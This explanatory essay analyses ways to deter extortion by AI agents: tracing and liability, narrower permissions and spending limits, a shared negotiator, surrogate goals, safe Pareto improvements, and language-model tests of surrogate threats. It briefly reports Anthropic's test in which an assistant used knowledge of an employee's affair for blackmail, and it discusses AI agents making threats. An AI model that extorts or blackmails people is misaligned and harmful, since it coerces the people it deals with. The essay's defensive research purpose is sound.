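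Penalties deter attackers only if investigators trace threats reasonably often. Suppose an attacker demands $700, spends $0.70 on each threat and gets paid 28.8 per cent of the time, the rate Chainalysis estimated for ransomware in 2025. Ignoring the cost of failed attacks, the average profit is about $201 per threat. To remove that profit, the penalty must exceed about $201,000 if investigators trace one threat in 1,000, but only about $4,000 if they trace one in 20.

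Heavier fines can't always make up for poor tracing, because an operator who owns $10,000 can't pay more than that. Investigators would have to trace about 2 per cent of threats for fines alone to deter this operator. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that the prospect of legal punishment may be a main reason extortion is fairly rare in human society, and that future agents should all have enough to lose for punishment to deter them. Compulsory liability insurance would be one way to arrange this. Insurers might then insist on logs and spending limits, as kidnap insurers insist on guards.

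Registration would work best between agents that choose to do business. A company could tell its purchasing agent to ignore any seller without a valid identifier. But an extortionist can threaten a victim who never agreed to deal with them. A criminal can also run an unregistered model on a private computer or attack from a country that won't cooperate with investigators. Enforcement in some countries could therefore push threats towards victims elsewhere.

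Making operators liable also gives criminals a new threat. A criminal who stole a company's credentials could say, "Pay us, or your agent will start blackmailing people in your name." Courts would need to let operators show that someone else had taken control of their agent, without letting guilty operators escape liability by falsely claiming the same thing.

An operator who is liable for an agent's actions will probably want to be able to overrule it. That makes the agent's threats less credible, because the operator can cancel a threat before the agent carries it out. But it also weakens an agent's promise to refuse demands, because a frightened operator can pay anyway. Hostage-takers have long exploited the same weakness in governments.

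Tracing helps legitimate deterrence by showing victims whom to sue, but badly written liability rules could weaken that deterrence. For example, if a court treated every conditional warning as a threat, an agent could no longer safely tell a debtor that its owner would sue if the debt went unpaid.

### Leaving less to threaten

In Selten's model, the best demand is proportional to *W*, the target's loss if the threatener carries out the threat. With his constant *a* at 0.5 and no chance of capture, the best demand is a third of *W*. If each threat costs $70, a target with less than $210 at stake isn't worth threatening. If the cost falls to $0.70, that limit falls to $2.10. So when threats are cheap, having little to lose protects a target much less, unless it can reduce its possible loss to almost nothing.

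Many ransomware victims have found that backups can let them recover encrypted files without paying. For other kinds of harm, the nearest equivalent is to restrict what agents can see and do. In Anthropic's blackmail test, an assistant that saw only the messages it needed wouldn't have learned of Kyle's affair, and one that needed approval to send email would have found it hard to expose him. These are inferences from the scenario's design, and the experiment didn't test either restriction.

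Spending limits also protect a target, because an agent that can't transfer more than $100 can't pay a $1,000 ransom. The threatener may still threaten the person who can raise the limit. *Factors of extortion scenarios* also suggests holding resources that are useless to a threatener, such as knowledge, instead of flexible ones such as money. For example, a company might give its agent credit with approved suppliers and no cash.

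None of this helps much once someone has copied private data, so a company also has to avoid collecting or exposing such data.

Protection may also just move threats to someone else. Suppose a gang has enough staff to attack 20 of 100 companies each month. If 40 companies install backups, the gang can attack 20 of the other 60, and the number of victims stays the same. An automated attacker that already threatens all 100 has nobody left to switch to, so if 40 install backups, only 60 still have a reason to pay. Automation can therefore reduce this displacement, although it greatly increases the total number of threats.

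Backups and narrow permissions hardly affect legitimate deterrence. Hiding an operator's assets would weaken it, because a company that can avoid paying fines has less reason to control its agents.

### A shared negotiator

When companies decide separately whether to pay, each ignores most of the harm its payment does to others. Suppose paying $1,000 to avoid a $10,000 loss attracts later demands that cost 20 companies $200 each. A company acting alone counts only its own $200, so it pays if it thinks the threatener has more than a 12 per cent chance of carrying out the threat. A negotiator acting for all 20 counts the full $4,000 and pays only if that chance exceeds 50 per cent.

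To build such a service, companies could program their agents to pass any demand that looks like extortion to the negotiator. The negotiator would have the authority to pay and would keep a record of earlier demands, settlements and broken promises, roughly as the Lloyd's insurers do for kidnapping. The service would lower both *r* and *D*.

The records might also expose implicit extortion, which a single company can't easily tell from real customer complaints. If 30 unrelated companies get similar complaints whenever they make changes that hurt the same rival, the negotiator has good reason to suspect that rival.

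Slow haggling would work as badly against AI extortion as it does against ransomware, so an AI negotiator would have to rely more on its records and on its clients' ability to refuse demands together.

*Factors of extortion scenarios* shows why it matters whether targets act together. In its example, Alice's button destroys $1,000 belonging to each of ten people instead of $10,000 belonging to Bob. She can threaten each of them without fearing the others unless the ten coordinate, in which case she can take little from any one of them and may face retaliation from all ten. When she threatens everyone at once, each victim has a reason to hold out and let the others pay, and anyone who does pay may suffer anyway because someone else refused. The essay leaves open whether a target would do better to split into many parts or join with others.

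Free-riding is a problem for the service as well. A company that doesn't join still benefits when fewer people pay threateners, and *Factors of extortion scenarios* predicts that the most vulnerable agents will contribute most to any common defence. Companies outside the service would also become more attractive targets. If a negotiator covering 60 per cent of targets refused every demand and half of the rest paid, 20 per cent of all targets would still pay, which is more than enough for a threatener with low costs.

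The negotiator would also be dangerous if it worked too well. It would know what each client can afford and the most each would pay. If it represented most buyers of a service, it could use that knowledge to force down an honest supplier's price and describe the supplier's refusal to sell for less as extortion. It could also extort its own clients by threatening to leave them undefended. Anyone who broke into its records would learn every client's weak points.

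A law could limit the negotiator to extortion cases and forbid it to discuss ordinary prices. Auditors would have to check compliance regularly. Without such limits, clients could also use their collective strength to resist a creditor with a fair claim.

### Surrogate goals

Under any of these measures, targets would still refuse some threats, and threateners would carry them out. A surrogate goal is a harmless aim added to an agent so that threats target it instead of what the agent's owner values. Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in 2016 and Tobias Baumann named it in 2017, according to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems.

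In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines an agent that faces death threats. It decides to care as much about preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere 42.82 centimetres across as it does about avoiding death. Extortioners can then threaten to make the sphere instead, and nobody dies if the agent refuses and they carry out the threat.

The same method would work for Bob if his agent treated the burning of $500 of Alice's money as seriously as the loss of $10,000 of Bob's. If the agent pays nine times in ten and Alice always carries out a refused threat, she carries out one threat in ten.

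| Alice's threat | Alice's average gain | Bob's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Press the button | $850 | $1,900 |
| Burn $500 of her own money | $850 | $900 |

Alice earns the same from either threat, so she has no reason to punish Bob for adopting the goal. Bob is $1,000 better off on average because a refusal no longer costs him anything. He still loses $900, and Baumann accepts that surrogate goals don't stop extortioners from getting richer.

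Alice also has no reason to switch to the harmless threat if both threats earn her the same amount. Bob could make the switch slightly profitable by having his agent give in just as often when she threatens to burn only $490. He could instead make the agent give in less often to real threats, but then it might respond badly to a threatener who hadn't noticed the surrogate goal.

### An agreement that can't make either side worse off

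Two sides that threaten each other can use a similar arrangement. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, imagine two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert. Each appoints a negotiator who can either demand the desert or hold back. Each negotiator can also raise an army, and always will, because a country with an army can invade one without. If both demand the desert, they fight a devastating war.

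The countries could jointly tell their negotiators to raise no armies and to bargain as if conflicting demands would still lead to war. For example, they could pay the negotiators according to the old payoffs. In the table, Aliceland's payoff comes first.

| Who demands the desert | Countries' payoffs with armies | Payoffs the negotiators act on under the agreement | Countries' payoffs under the agreement |
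|---|---|---|---|
| Both | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The negotiators face the same choices and payoffs as before, so they should make the same demands. If they would have gone to war, each country now gets 1 instead of −3, and otherwise nothing changes. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this a safe Pareto improvement, meaning a change that leaves every side at least as well off whatever the negotiators would have done.

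The gain from the agreement depends on how often war would otherwise break out, though the countries don't need to predict this. In the game's symmetric equilibrium, each negotiator demands the desert a quarter of the time, so war breaks out one time in 16. Each country then averages 0.75, compared with 1 under the agreement.

The argument assumes that the negotiators never choose an option that is worse for them than another whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. Each country's instruction must also apply only if the other country has given the matching one. Otherwise Bobbesia could send an army against an unarmed Aliceland.

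### Why a side might still refuse

Knowing that war is impossible might make a country more aggressive. Suppose Aliceland replaces its negotiator with one who always demands the desert, while Bobbesia's still demands it a quarter of the time. Under the agreement, Aliceland then averages 1.75 and Bobbesia 0.25. Bobbesia would have averaged 0.75 with the original negotiators and no agreement, so it should sign only if it is confident that Aliceland won't replace its negotiator in this way.

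The Center on Long-Term Risk discusses two possible safeguards in its 2026 research agenda. The first requires an agent to make the same demands whether or not the other side joins the agreement. The second requires it to make the demands it would have made if it had known in advance that the other side wouldn't join. An agent could pass the first test and fail the second. For instance, it might demand 60 per cent of a disputed resource from everyone, but only because it expects most others to join and so make conflict less damaging. Without that expectation, it would have demanded 50 per cent. Researchers haven't settled whether an agreement needs the stricter test.

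DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, give conditions under which each side would choose to take part. Their agents are programs that can read each other's code. Each program first works out what would happen if both stuck to their original demands. If that would be bad for both, they look for a better outcome that both will accept.

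In an example from DiGiovanni and colleagues, two assistants arrange a meeting for their owners. The first slot gives the owners 3 points and 1 point, the second gives them 1 and 3, and the third gives them 1 each. If each assistant insists on its owner's favourite, there is no meeting and both owners get nothing. Programs that can renegotiate could fall back on the third slot. Neither owner risks a worse deal by accepting this fallback, because each would also get 1 point by giving in completely. The researchers prove that, under their assumptions, each side prefers a program that guarantees it at least this much.

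The proofs assume that agents don't expect others to punish them for being willing to renegotiate. The Center on Long-Term Risk finds this plausible, but notes that an agent might bargain harder against anyone who uses such agreements, without examining their program closely. The proofs also assume that both sides commit at the same time, while real agents may commit in sequence. The Center's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* adds that the ability to read code might make aggressive commitments more credible too.

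### Making the goal believable

A surrogate goal works only if threateners believe the agent will act on it. Bob's owner loses nothing when Alice burns her own money, so he would like Bob to refuse whenever she threatens to do so. But if he can overrule Bob, Alice has good reason to threaten the owner's real money instead. The owner therefore has to give up some control over Bob, so a surrogate goal depends on commitment, just as extortion does.

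Baumann notes in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that people usually judge what an agent wants by watching what it does. But an agent with a well-designed surrogate goal about platinum spheres shouldn't spend its owner's money hunting for them, so its everyday behaviour will give threateners no evidence that it cares about them. Letting others inspect the agent might solve this problem.

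Threateners may also have private information about what their threats would cost them to carry out. Bob might think that pressing the button costs Alice $500 when it really costs her $300. She would then rather threaten to press it than threaten to burn $500. Bob could make the harmless threat cheaper to be safe, but making it too cheap would encourage extortion.

Surrogate goals also work less well in groups. If several relatives want Alice to live, a threat to kill her puts pressure on the whole family. But if each relative has chosen a different surrogate goal, a threat to any one of these goals puts pressure on only one person, so an extortioner who wants to threaten them all may go back to threatening Alice. Baumann suggests that people's surrogate goals should be as similar to each other as their real goals are, but there is no obvious way to coordinate this.

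### Tests with language models

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested whether a language model could respond to harmless threats as it does to real ones. They wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant unless its owner buys an advertisement. In the matching version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money.

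The simplest method was a prompt explaining surrogate goals. The second was fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples of the desired responses. The third had separate steps in which the model checked whether a message contained a surrogate threat, translated it into the corresponding real threat, and then answered the translation without seeing the original. The fourth added fine-tuning for the translation step.

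Fine-tuning and the step-by-step method both matched the model's usual responses closely, and the simple prompt did much worse. In 1,216 scenarios where money might burn for other reasons, such as a bush fire, the step-by-step method changed the models' choices by only about 1 to 5 percentage points, and fine-tuning changed them by about 9. The simple prompt changed them by a little over 5 points when models could reason before answering and by more than 10 when they couldn't.

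Separating the steps probably helped because the model chose its answer without information that the threat was harmless. A model with that information has the same reason as Bob's owner to refuse.

The experiment tested only targets, with no threatener that could decide whether to believe in the surrogate goal, so it can't show that threats would shift to that goal. The models, which date from 2023 and 2024, could only give in or refuse. In preliminary tests, some seemed never to give in to threats, while others gave in to pointless ones, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, about as often as to real ones. The researchers had to write prompts that corrected both behaviours before they could test anything else.

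### Paying to avoid a crash

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, looked for ways to make safe agreements possible in more games. In their approach, players commit in advance to act on the result of a harmless stand-in game, which they might play by writing their choices on paper.

One version brings in an outside investor. In an example game of Chicken, each driver loses 9 points in a crash, while every other outcome gives the two drivers 6 points in total. If the stand-in game ends in a crash, the drivers instead choose an outcome worth 6 points in total and pay the investor 24, which leaves them with −9 each, the same as in a real crash. If each driver goes straight one time in six, a crash happens one time in 36, so the investor should pay up to two thirds of a point in advance for the chance of receiving 24.

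The drivers keep that payment whatever happens, so their average total rises from about 5.3 points to 6. They have the same incentive to swerve because they still lose just as many points in a crash. This is insurance in reverse, since the drivers receive a fixed sum first and pay out if they crash. The arrangement would fail if the investor could influence the drivers, because the investor profits from crashes.

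Sauerberg and Oesterheld also generated 50,000 random games of each size from three to nine options per player. Letting the players pay each other made safe agreements much more common and more valuable. It also tended to make choosing an agreement harder, because the players could argue over how to divide the gains. These were calculations on abstract games and did not involve language models.

### How the designs compare

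| Design | What it changes | Does it need wide participation? | Does it move threats elsewhere? | Could it weaken legitimate deterrence? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training choices | Compliance rate in training, reward from threats | Yes, because other developers' agents can still threaten | Yes, if agents learn to pick out weak targets | Yes, if penalties catch honest warnings | AI experiments on opponents and ethical training; inference on penalties |
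| Tracing and liability | *q* and *X* | Yes, across countries and hosting companies | Yes, towards places with weak enforcement | Only if the rules are too broad | Inference from kidnapping |
| Less leverage | *W*, and so *D* | No | Yes, if attackers can handle only a few victims | Hardly, unless operators hide their assets | Ransomware; inference for AI agents |
| Shared negotiator | *r* and *D* | Yes | Yes, towards outsiders | Yes, if it resists fair claims | Inference from kidnap insurance |
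| Surrogate goals | The harm done by a carried-out threat | One target can start alone, but two-sided agreements need both | No, if threats stay equally profitable | Possibly, because owners have less to fear | Theory; tests of how language models respond |

Some of these designs could interfere with each other. Baumann points out that a surrogate threat may attract extortioners because it may be legal, unlike a death threat. If operators were liable only for threats of real harm, Alice could lawfully extort Bob by threatening his surrogate goal. To prevent this, the law would have to punish the demand equally for either kind of threat.

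The order in which a target adopts these deterrents may matter too. Threateners have a reason to punish anyone who announces a policy of never paying, because the policy costs them money. Baumann therefore suggests adopting a surrogate goal first, so that any punishment falls on the surrogate goal. The Center on Long-Term Risk also thinks surrogate goals may work only if agents adopt them before making other bargaining commitments. It warns that requiring human approval for any change to an AI system's goals could block surrogate goals if a conflict had left no human able to approve.

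But a surrogate goal can't deflect threats from a program that sends the same message to thousands of addresses without checking what the recipients care about. A good backup is more useful against such a program.
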